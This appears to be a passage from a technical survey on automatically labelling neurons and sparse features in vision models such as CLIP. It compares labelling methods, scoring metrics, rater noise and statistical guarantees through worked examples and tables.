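A score of 0.04 is easy to reach when the neuron's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, because only about 8% of each has to overlap with the other. But a neuron that marks few positions cannot reach 0.04 on a very common concept. For example, a neuron that marks 0.5% of all positions can score at most about 0.025 on a colour that covers a fifth of all pixels, even if every position it marks has that colour.

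Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of neurons would get labels. When they replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with such mixtures, the number of distinct concepts that matched fell by 80%. Single neurons therefore fit human concepts much better than random mixtures do. But some mixtures still passed, so a passing score alone is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

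Because the vocabulary is closed, a neuron that tracks a concept missing from Broden will get either no label or the label of an overlapping concept. The method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels described each neuron's top image regions, using only neurons with a human-written description that other raters had accepted. The raters approved 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for the human descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure to Broden's limited range of colours and textures.

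### CLIP as the source of concept labels

Adding a concept to Broden means labelling pixels by hand. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided this by using CLIP to estimate which concepts fit which images. The method can label neurons in any vision network, and its candidate pool can be any list of texts (they mostly used the 20,000 most common English words). It has three steps:

1. Encode the probe images and the candidate texts with CLIP, and store the inner product of every image $i$ with every text $t$ in a matrix $P$.
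2. Run the examined network on the same images and average the neuron's activation map to get one number per image.
3. Compare these numbers with each text's column of $P$, and assign the text that fits best.

The result depends heavily on how one measures the fit. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, whose correct labels are the class names. With those names as the candidates, cosine similarity found the correct label for 15.9% of the neurons, while their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, found it for 95.0%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

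SoftWPMI first converts the similarities into probabilities, as if CLIP had to choose one text for each image:

$$p(t\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{it}}}{\sum_s e^{aP_{is}}}$$

Here $a$ is a constant. Each image also gets a weight $w_{ik}$, the assumed probability that it belongs to the set of images that represent what neuron $k$ detects. The score of text $t$ is then

$$S(t,k)=\sum_i\log\big[1+w_{ik}\,(p(t\mid x_i)-1)\big]-\lambda\log p(t)$$

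The weight falls steadily from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have zero weight, so they add nothing to the sum. Because the weights stay below 1, a single odd image can't rule out a good label. If CLIP gives a text almost no probability on the hundredth image, the text loses about 3.5 points, whereas a weight of 1 would put no limit on the loss. The last term, $p(t)$, estimates how well the text fits the top images of the layer's neurons in general, so subtracting its logarithm penalises words that suit almost any neuron.

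Output neurons are about the most favourable test case, because training ties each one to a named class. For hidden neurons, Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge whether labels fitted the ten most activating images. They counted "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, and the average was 0.655. In a later study with paid online raters, the labels averaged 3.57 out of 5. Words drawn at random from the candidate pool averaged 2.61, so a rating near the middle of such a scale is weak evidence that a label fits.

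The most common problem is that top images share more than one property. In the first layer of one classifier, CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron "zebra" although it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" although it probably detects blue. It also failed to identify a third neuron as activating on white backgrounds. The top images for the "zebra" neuron could all show both zebras and stripes, in which case the score cannot distinguish the two. CLIP-Dissect is also prone to this mistake because it averages over the activation map, which discards where in the image the neuron was active.

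Looking at images with lower activations can reveal that a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the other two samples were only loosely related to them. A poor fit in those samples doesn't always count against the label. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so even a perfect detector for one class would have no correct images left after the top 0.1%.

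The probe dataset may also contain no images of what the neuron detects. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has no birds or dogs. With it as the probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect still found the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons and the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. For example, it correctly labelled a neuron for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. But most of the labels were wrong, and someone looking at the images couldn't have told which ones were correct.

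### Captioning the most activating images

Some neurons have no suitable one-word label. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, give the example of a neuron that activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Their system, MILAN, writes a description from the 15 images that activate a neuron most, with the active region marked in each.

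Ordinary caption datasets describe whole scenes, so Hernandez and colleagues collected their own. They showed people the marked regions for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each neuron. From these descriptions they trained one model to estimate $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the set of regions $E$. A second model estimates $p(d)$, the probability of the description for any neuron at all. MILAN generates a list of likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

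$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

As in CLIP-Dissect, the second term penalises descriptions that would fit anything. Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, because the full penalty also discourages common words such as "the" and leads to clumsy sentences.

MILAN's mistakes often come from the step that turns images into text. It mislabelled unfamiliar content, for example describing brass instruments as noodle dishes. Other descriptions were vague ("similar color patterns") or described the surroundings instead of the marked region. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes.

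On networks that MILAN had not seen in training, its descriptions were more similar to the human ones (scores of 0.31 to 0.38) than Network Dissection's labels were (0.21 to 0.25). This comparison is hard to trust because Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, that labelling every neuron "depictions" matched these human descriptions better than any labelling method did. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that generic text comes closest to all their descriptions.

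Bai and colleagues' own method, Describe-and-Dissect, needs no training because it combines existing models. For each neuron, it runs as follows:

1. Add crops of the most active regions to the probe dataset.
2. Have BLIP, an image-captioning model, write a caption for each of the most activating images.
3. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise what most of the captions have in common, in five candidate descriptions.
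4. Generate ten images from each candidate with Stable Diffusion, run them through the examined network, and choose the candidate whose images activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original top images.

GPT-3.5 receives only the captions, so anything that BLIP leaves out is lost before the third step. Suppose a neuron detects diagonal stripes and its top images show a tie, a zebra and a road barrier. Captions such as "a man in a suit" and "a zebra in a field" mention the objects but not the stripes, so the summary can't recover them. Cropping reduces this problem, but a crop of a zebra's flank may still get the caption "a zebra". The fourth step can only choose among the five candidates, so it doesn't help if none of them mentions stripes. This step improved the average rating by human judges only slightly, from 3.84 to 3.97 out of 5, and not at all in the first of the four layers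 tested.

In a larger comparison on an ImageNet classifier, Describe-and-Dissect got an average rating of 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect, 3.21 for MILAN and 3.14 for Network Dissection. Raters chose the Describe-and-Dissect description as the best of the four for 51% of the neurons. However, they judged each description against ten top images, which Bai and colleagues selected with their own method. The study therefore shows that people find these descriptions accurate for the top images, but it provides no evidence about how the neurons behave on the rest of the dataset.

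Free text isn't always much better than single words. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP's captions with the closest of 20,000 English words and changed nothing else, the results were almost as good for output neurons. They were noticeably worse in the middle layers, where neurons respond to things that are harder to name.

Another of their experiments shows how the choice of probe images can produce an irrelevant label. They examined a network that sorts satellite images into ten types of land cover, using a probe dataset that also included ImageNet and Broden. In one layer, 41.65% of the neurons got labels about fishing. Removing all these neurons left the accuracy for every land-cover class unchanged to two decimal places. Most likely, these neurons hardly respond to satellite images, and the label describes how they react to ordinary photographs that the network would never process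 in use.

### Naming a sparse feature by its direction

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, label sparse features without using any images at the naming stage. They trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image representations, so each feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_j$ lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. The label is the word $w$ from a candidate pool $\mathcal{V}$ whose text vector $T(w)$ has the highest cosine with that direction:

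$$\text{label}(j)=\arg\max_{w\in\mathcal{V}}\;\cos\big(\mathbf{v}_j,\,T(w)\big)$$

The reasoning is that if the autoencoder has separated CLIP's representation into single concepts, each direction should resemble the CLIP text vector of a word likely to appear in a matching caption. The candidate labels were again the 20,000 most common English words, which include adjectives, and some of the resulting labels are "turquoise", "striped" and "smiling". For the feature labelled "asleep", the top images from four datasets show sleeping animals of different species.

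Rao and colleagues picked these examples from features with a high cosine. In their user study of features with high, intermediate and low cosines, the labels became less accurate as the cosine fell. The top images also had less in common, so some low-cosine features may not have a simple meaning. A low cosine is therefore a useful sign that a label may be wrong, but a high cosine is weaker evidence that it is right. The closest word in the pool can still be wrong, as with the palm-tree head that TEXTSPAN would label with a sentence about Bora Bora.

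A label from this method describes only the feature's direction, so it starts as an output claim, like a TEXTSPAN label. Treating it as an input claim requires a separate check that the feature activates on images of what the label names. The method also can't be used directly on an autoencoder from an earlier layer, because that autoencoder's directions don't lie in the space of the text vectors.

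### A worked example of the embedding-alignment score

Dreyer and colleagues labelled CLIP's sparse features by a mixture of these approaches. They took a feature's most activating images, encoded them with MobileCLIP-S2 (a separate, compact model of the CLIP type) and averaged the resulting vectors to get $\bar{x}_j$. They then scored each text $t$ in the candidate pool by its cosine with this average, minus the cosine of an empty prompt $t_\varnothing$:

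$$s_j(t)=\frac{\bar{x}_j\cdot t}{\|\bar{x}_j\|\,\|t\|}-\frac{\bar{x}_j\cdot t_\varnothing}{\|\bar{x}_j\|\,\|t_\varnothing\|}$$

The text with the highest score becomes the label. The candidate texts were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with many more classes.

In an invented example, with invented numbers, a feature responds to any black-and-white check pattern. Its four most activating images show three chessboards and a chequered racing flag. The pool contains "chessboard", "tablecloth" and "flag" but no text about check patterns. Each image vector has length one, and their average has length 0.8. A text's cosine with the average is the mean of its cosines with the four images, divided by 0.8.

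| Text | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 | Racing flag | Mean | Cosine with the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chessboard" | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| "tablecloth" | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "flag" | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| empty prompt | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 | |

The feature gets the label "chessboard". If the probe dataset had contained more motor-racing images, the top images might have been three flags and one chessboard. With the same numbers for each kind of image, the cosine would be 0.31 for "flag" and 0.25 for "chessboard", so the label would be "flag". The feature itself would be unchanged, and both labels are wrong in the same way.

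Subtracting the empty prompt's score lowers every text's score by the same 0.20, so the same label still wins. The size of the score matters when comparing features with each other or setting a minimum score for accepting a label. A score of zero means that the label fits the images no better than an empty prompt does.

The cosine's division by 0.8 also removes information about how much the top images have in common, because the average of several vectors is shorter the more they differ. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the top images separately and called it "clarity". Most of the 17,455 features they examined in one CLIP model had unexpectedly low clarity, but the formula still gives them a label.

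The score can reveal gaps in the candidate pool that a label alone would not. Dreyer and colleagues searched for strongly activating features whose best label had a low score. They found features for clip art, video-game graphics, watermarks and car logos, which the class names don't cover well. But this search only finds features that are far from every text in the pool. It would probably miss the check-pattern feature, because "chessboard" fits that feature's top images well.

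### Labelling CLIP with another CLIP model

When one CLIP model labels another, both may make the same mistake. For example, a feature might activate when the word "pizza" is written somewhere in the picture, such as on a menu or a delivery van. If the labelling model also places pictures of the written word close to the text "pizza", the feature gets that label with a high score, and readers will assume it detects food. Shared errors like this raise the score, so requiring a minimum score does not filter them out.

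Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous language may affect MobileCLIP-S2 too. In all the CLIP models they tested, which differed in size and training data, they found confusion between the meanings of words such as "crane" and errors caused by writing in images. They didn't run this test on MobileCLIP-S2, but it probably has at least some of these problems because it is the same type of model.

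Whether the overlap matters depends on what the label is used to claim. Discover-then-Name uses the text encoder of the model it examines. This is the right encoder for a claim about output, because saying that a feature pushes CLIP's representation towards "pizza" means that it pushes towards the vector CLIP assigns to that word, including any confusions in that vector. The circularity becomes a problem when someone reads the same label as a statement about what is in the images.

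This problem is smaller when CLIP-Dissect labels an ordinary image classifier, because CLIP and the classifier learned from different data in different ways. The method still depends on what CLIP can recognise, and Oikarinen and Weng warn that it may fail on networks for specialised material such as astronomical images.

People can make the same mistake as a labelling model. Human annotators also described the neuron that probably detects blue as responding to underwater scenes, presumably because the top images all showed water. Telling the two explanations apart requires images with only one of the properties, such as a picture of a blue wall. For this reason, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* that a label inferred from a probe dataset is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new images.

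### Would another run give the same label?

Concept matching and direction matching involve no random choices once the images, texts and models are fixed, so running them again gives the same label. Changing those inputs may change the label, and retraining the autoencoder may change the features themselves.

The clearest figures come from Oikarinen and Weng's test on the 1,000 output neurons. They kept the network, the candidate pool and the scoring function the same and changed only the probe dataset:

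| Probe dataset | Neurons with the correct label |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | 95.4% |
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% |
| Broden | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% |

Switching the probe dataset from ImageNet's validation set to CIFAR-100 must have changed the labels of at least 488 neurons, because the number of correct labels fell from 950 to 462. These neurons have unambiguous meanings, and the correct label was always among the candidates. Labels for hidden neurons could well be less stable, although nobody can count their errors in the same way. The best results came from probe images like those the network was trained on. This is a problem for CLIP because it was trained on a huge, varied collection of web images, and any convenient probe dataset covers only part of that collection.

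The labels also depend on the pool of candidate words. In another test on the same neurons, Oikarinen and Weng used common English words instead of class names and measured how close the chosen word was in meaning to the correct class. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average rose from 0.42 with 3,000 words to 0.53 with 20,000, so some labels changed just because a better word had become available.

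Methods that use a language model add another source of variation. In their survey of work on language models, Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt's wording and the model that writes them, and that these models often produce overly broad summaries. Describe-and-Dissect has the same weakness in its third step. For one neuron, GPT-3.5's first candidate was "Visual Elements", and the method replaced it with "colorful festive settings" only in the step that uses generated images.

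A label can also be stable across runs and still be wrong. The check-pattern feature would get the label "chessboard" every time if the probe images stayed the same. Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the probe datasets have little in common, because the two sets of top images are then less likely to share an incidental property.

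## Scoring a label against recorded activations

Raters and captioning models usually see only a component's top images, so a label can fit those images and still be wrong about the rest of the probe dataset. Testing a label on the whole dataset requires two lists, one of how strongly each image activates the component and one of whether each image shows what the label names. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that the tests in 19 earlier studies all compare two such lists, although the tests look very different. They call this common form NeuronEval.

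### Two vectors and a metric

For a component $k$ and a probe dataset of $n$ images, the activation vector $a_k$ contains the component's activation on each image. The concept vector $c_t$ contains the probability that each image shows the concept named by label $t$, such as the share of raters who said it did. A metric computes a score from the two vectors.

Many metrics need yes-or-no values. $B(a_k)$ is 1 for the images with the highest activations (the top 5%, for example) and 0 for all others. $B(c_t)$ is 1 wherever the concept's probability is at least 0.5. The product $B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)$ is then the number of images that both activate the component and show the concept, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the number of ones in a vector. The main metrics are:

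$$\text{Recall}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\|B(a_k)\|_1}\qquad\text{Precision}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\|B(c_t)\|_1}$$

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{B(a_k)\cdot B(c_t)}{\big\|\max\big(B(a_k),\,B(c_t)\big)\big\|_1}$$

$$\text{Correlation}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\big([a_k]_i-\mu(a_k)\big)\big([c_t]_i-\mu(c_t)\big)}{\sigma(a_k)\,\sigma(c_t)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Recall is the share of active images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the component. In these definitions, the label is a prediction of the component's activity. Some papers instead treat the component as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. The maximum in the formula for IoU (intersection over union) is taken separately for each image, so the denominator counts the images that activate the component, show the concept or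 both. Network Dissection applies the same measure to pixels.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with a neuron that is active only on pets. The probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Images that show it | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
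| "animal" | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" gets perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and "dog" gets perfect precision because every image of a dog activates it. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" on precision, so only IoU ranks it above both.

Showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the label fits amounts to measuring recall. The user studies of CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect worked this way, so their ratings can't show that a label is too broad. Studies use this design largely because it takes little work, since raters only have to look at the active images.

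### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics share the weaknesses of recall and precision by deliberately corrupting the concept vectors of units with a known or best-fitting concept. The missing-labels test sets a random half of the vector's ones to zero, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds ones for random images until the vector has twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change should lower the score.

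They ran both tests on eight groups of units from vision and language models. The table gives the average share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001, with each metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Metric | How it compares the two vectors | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | See the formula above | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | Correlation without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% |
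| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off on $c_t$ moves | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | See the formula above | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Recall | See the formula above | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Share of active images with the concept, averaged with the share of inactive images without it | 98.7% | 53.7% |
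| AUC | Chance that a random active image has a higher concept value than a random inactive one (ties count half) | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample in which half the images are top images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | See the formula above | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with the two vectors swapped | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Inverse AUC | AUC with the two vectors swapped | 52.8% | 100.0% |
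| Mean activation difference | Mean activation on images with the concept, minus the mean on the others | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of images on which the two vectors agree | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks instead of values | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same on a sample in which half the images are top images | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| WPMI | Log-probability of the concept on active images, minus a penalty for common concepts | 95.9% | 58.8% |
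| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with the two vectors swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% |

A metric passes if the share is above 90% on each test, both here and for simulated neurons that match their concept perfectly. The first five metrics pass. WPMI and inverse AUPRC are borderline, because WPMI passes only with some settings and inverse AUPRC fails in the simulation when about half of the images show the concept. The other eleven fail. Precision's 45.7% is expected by chance, since deleting labels at random doesn't change precision on average.

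### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Suppose a probe dataset has 10,000 images and a neuron is active, with value 1, on exactly the 100 that show its concept. Every metric in the next table then gives the neuron's correct label a score of 1. The table shows each metric's score when 50 of those 100 images lose their concept label, or when 100 other images wrongly get one.

| Metric | Half the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
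|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.995 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 |

Inverse AUC compares each labelled image with each unlabelled one. After the deletion, 50 of the 9,950 unlabelled images show the concept and tie with the labelled ones. The other 9,900 are inactive and rank below the labelled ones. The score is $(9{,}900+0.5\times 50)/9{,}950\approx 0.997$, even though half of the labels are gone. IoU leaves out images that neither activate the neuron nor show the concept, so their number doesn't affect it.

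A drop of 0.0025 still counts as a decrease under the 0.001 threshold. With 10 active images instead of 100, the drop would be 0.00025, which is too small to count. Many concepts are this rare in practice. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, and the autoencoder of Dreyer and colleagues has at most 64 of its 30,000 features active at once, so the average feature can be active on at most about 0.2% of images.

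Top-and-random sampling fails for a related reason. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version that used 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random images. If a label wrongly covers an extra 1% of the dataset, the chance that none of the 25 random images comes from that 1% is about $0.99^{25}\approx 0.78$, so most samples do not reveal the error. In the simulation with a concept present in 1% of inputs, the score fell in only 22.6% of runs.

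Errors in real labels may not be random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier with real categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They replaced each concept with the next broader one or with its largest subcategory. The percentages changed for some metrics, but the same five passed.

The metrics that pass also have weaknesses. IoU and F1 pass only on average. For the output neurons of one scene classifier, deleting half of the labels lowered these scores for only 56.8% of neurons. Cosine similarity depends on a component's average activation. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons with known concepts, cosine similarity almost completely failed to pick out the correct labels, while the other metrics' results did not change.

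They also tested how well each metric separates correct from incorrect labels when it scores every pair of neuron and label. On a scale where 1 means all correct pairs score above all incorrect ones, correlation averaged 0.88 over ten settings, cosine 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Recall reached 0.67 and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. Most of the neurons tested were output neurons, which have unusually clear meanings, so the ranking may not carry over to hidden ones. Correlation is still the best default, because it scored highest here and needs no cut-off for deciding when a neuron is active.

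No metric can distinguish between two labels that have the same concept vector. For example, "chessboard" and "check pattern" have the same vector when chessboards are the only check patterns in the probe dataset. The probe dataset should exclude the images used to produce the label, since a label chosen to fit those images will tend to score well on them.

### Who decides whether the concept is present

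The concept vector $c_t$ comes from people, a dataset's existing annotations, or another model. Each source introduces errors, and a metric can't distinguish an error in $c_t$ from an error in the label being scored.

Even small error rates badly distort a label's score when the concept is rare. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that paid online raters answered wrongly about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". An answer counted as wrong if it differed from ImageNet's label, so some of the errors may be ImageNet's.

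In the example with 10,000 images, one such rater per image would recognise the concept in 87 of the 100 images that show it and wrongly report it in 1,287 of the other 9,900. The correct label's IoU would fall from 1 to 0.06 and its correlation to 0.21. Its recall would still be 0.87, which is another reason recall looks attractive in user studies. A majority vote of three raters would lower the error rate to 4.6% if their mistakes were independent, but over 450 false reports would remain.

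The team's solution is to combine the ratings with Bayes' rule. If $\alpha$ of $m$ raters say yes, each with error rate $\eta$, and the concept is present in a share $\beta$ of images, the probability that it is present is

$$\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}+(1-\beta)\,\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

With $\eta=0.13$ and $\beta=0.01$, two yes votes out of three give a probability of only 6%, and even three out of three give 75%. The formula assumes that raters err independently, but all the raters may make the same mistake on a misleading image, such as one of a toy lizard.

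The other obstacle is cost, since having three raters label every image for a single pair of neuron and label would cost about $600. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore sample more often from images that activate the neuron and probably show the concept, according to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They then weight each sampled image to correct for how likely it was to be chosen, which top-and-random sampling does not do. Their sampling method reduced the number of images needed about thirtyfold, and the Bayesian step cut the cost by another factor of about five. Together they lowered the estimated cost of the team's comparison of labelling methods from $108,000 to $720.

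Existing datasets can also be wrong. CUB, a collection of bird photographs with labels for details such as wing colour, supplied the concepts for two of the eight groups of units in the sanity tests. Researchers often use CUB's species-level labels, so a photograph can count as showing a white belly even if the belly is hidden. According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), these labels agree with annotations of individual images only about 82–84% of the time, and leaving out annotations that people were unsure about hardly improves the agreement. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a case in which SigLIP seemed unable to express a concept, but the dataset's annotations were wrong.

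Using a model to fill in the concept vector takes little effort, but it can change the result considerably. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet classifier's output neurons, with candidate labels that included broader categories. When they replaced the dataset's labels with SigLIP's, correlation's score for separating correct from incorrect labels fell from 0.94 to 0.70, and AUPRC became the best metric. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) likewise found that concept labels from vision-language models can differ noticeably from expert annotations, even when experts wrote the concept descriptions. The size of the difference depended on the task.

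Debole and colleagues evaluate concepts with AUC, which they describe as robust when a concept is rare. They are right, and this is consistent with the sanity tests. A detector that always answers "absent" gets 99% accuracy on a concept present in 1% of images, but its AUC is only 0.5. AUC is therefore good at exposing a useless detector, but much worse at telling an excellent detector of a rare concept from one that raises many false alarms. In the example with 10,000 images, a detector that responds to all 100 images with the concept and to 100 others still gets an AUC of 0.995.

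The direction of the bias depends on whether the errors are related to the component. Unrelated errors usually lower the score of a correct label, as with the careless raters. When the component and the model that fills in $c_t$ make the same error, such as responding to the written word "pizza", a wrong label scores higher. Methods that generate test images from the label, such as CoSy, have a different bias, because they treat ordinary images as lacking the concept even when some show it.

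### Guarantees for a finite probe dataset

Even with a perfect concept vector, a label could win because of the particular images in the probe dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far a score can be from its true value, meaning its value over all images of the kind that the dataset samples. They assume that the images are independent draws and that the candidate pool $C$ is finite. For accuracy, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the scores of all candidates are then within

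$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of their true values. The size of the pool matters because with more candidates it is more likely that one of them fits by luck. For IoU, $n$ is the number of images that activate the component or show the concept, which can be far smaller than the dataset.

With 10,000 images and a pool of 20,000 words, measured accuracy is within 0.026 of its true value at 95% confidence. If only 100 images activate the component or show the concept, the margin of error for IoU is 0.26. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2,700 such images, or 270,000 images in total if they make up 1% of the dataset. These are worst-case limits and the usual error will be smaller, but a probe dataset of ordinary size can guarantee little about a rare feature.

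Accuracy needed the fewest images in the simulations by Yan and colleagues, but it fails both sanity tests. Both happen because most of the score comes from images that neither activate the component nor show the concept. A metric can therefore be easy to estimate precisely and still be a poor measure of how well the label fits.

Yan and colleagues also measured how often a labelling method gives a neuron the same label when the probe images change. They repeatedly resampled the original dataset with replacement and relabelled each neuron on every sample. For the last layer of a vision transformer, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label for a neuron appeared in 51.2% of runs on average, and about six labels were needed to cover 90% of runs. Network Dissection was much more stable on this network, at 91.3%, but reached only 27.8% on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

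Their method then reports a set of labels instead of one, adding the most frequent labels until the set covers, for example, 95 of 100 runs. They derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right label. The conditions for this guarantee include that the right label is in the candidate pool and that its true score exceeds every other label's by some margin. The guarantee doesn't apply to the check-pattern feature, however consistent the runs are, because its pool has no text about check patterns.

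The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative set can cause the same error in every run. The guarantees also assume that the concept vector is correct, and they apply only to images like those in the probe dataset. A guarantee based on ImageNet photographs wouldn't extend to the screenshots and diagrams that CLIP also processes.

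### Why attention heads don't fit

NeuronEval leaves out attention heads because their outputs are vectors, which don't give a list of scalar activations to use as $a_k$. The obvious way to reduce a head's output $c(I)$ to one number is to take its inner product with the label's text vector, $\langle c(I),t\rangle$.

Projecting the head's output onto the direction the label names assumes part of what the test should establish. The head can write into roughly 64 dimensions, and the projection keeps only one. A high score would show that this direction tracks the concept, but the head's output might vary mostly in other directions. Each candidate label would also get its own projection, so "locations" and "vegetation" would be scored against different numbers, and the same head could score well on both.

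The test becomes more circular if CLIP itself decides which images show the concept. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, CLIP's similarity between image and text is the sum of the head's own part, $\langle c(I),t\rangle$, and the contribution of everything else, $q(I)$. The covariance between the head's number and CLIP's judgement is therefore

$$\text{Var}\big(\langle c(I),t\rangle\big)+\text{Cov}\big(\langle c(I),t\rangle,\,q(I)\big)$$

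The first term is positive whenever the head's contribution varies, and TEXTSPAN maximises this term when it picks its first text. If the head accounts for a tenth of the variance in CLIP's similarity and its contribution is uncorrelated with the rest, then the correlation between its contribution and the similarity is $\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.32$, whatever the head responds to.

Human annotations would remove this overlap, but not the problem with the projection. A fairer test would reduce the head's output to a number without using the label, for example by projecting it onto the direction in which it varies most. The result would apply only to that direction, not to the whole head. Another option is to keep the label's text vector and calculate the same score for the other heads in the layer. If they track the concept equally well, the label doesn't identify anything specific to this head.

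## Testing a label with generated and edited images

A score based on recorded activations can't distinguish "chessboard" from "check pattern" if chessboards are the only check patterns in the probe dataset. Text-to-image models can address this by generating new images from the label. If the label correctly describes what activates a component, these images should activate it more than ordinary images do.

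### Comparing generated images with ordinary ones

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a procedure for comparing labelling methods:

1. Put the label into a prompt that begins "realistic photo of a close up of", and generate 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model.
2. Run these images and a control set of natural photographs through the network, and record the component's activation on each. For a network trained on ImageNet, the control set is ImageNet's validation set.
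3. Compare the two groups of activations using AUC (here, the chance that a random generated image activates the component more than a random control image) and the mean activation difference, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

The procedure only works if the generator draws what the label describes. To check this, Kopf and colleagues generated images for 50 ImageNet classes and used CLIP to measure their similarity to real photographs of the same class. The average cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.72 for most prompts and 0.64 for "a painting of". This check would be partly circular for components of CLIP itself, as is labelling CLIP with another CLIP model.

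On output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, the scores had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 when the labels were the correct class names. With randomly chosen class names, the average was between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The scores therefore separate correct labels from unrelated ones very well. But real labelling mistakes are usually harder to catch than a random class name, because a wrong label such as "zebra" for a stripe detector has a lot in common with the right one.

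The benchmark covers 50 random neurons from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. It compares MILAN and CLIP-Dissect with INVERT, which chooses among a dataset's annotated concepts by their AUC on natural images. The table shows the average AUC.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
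| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
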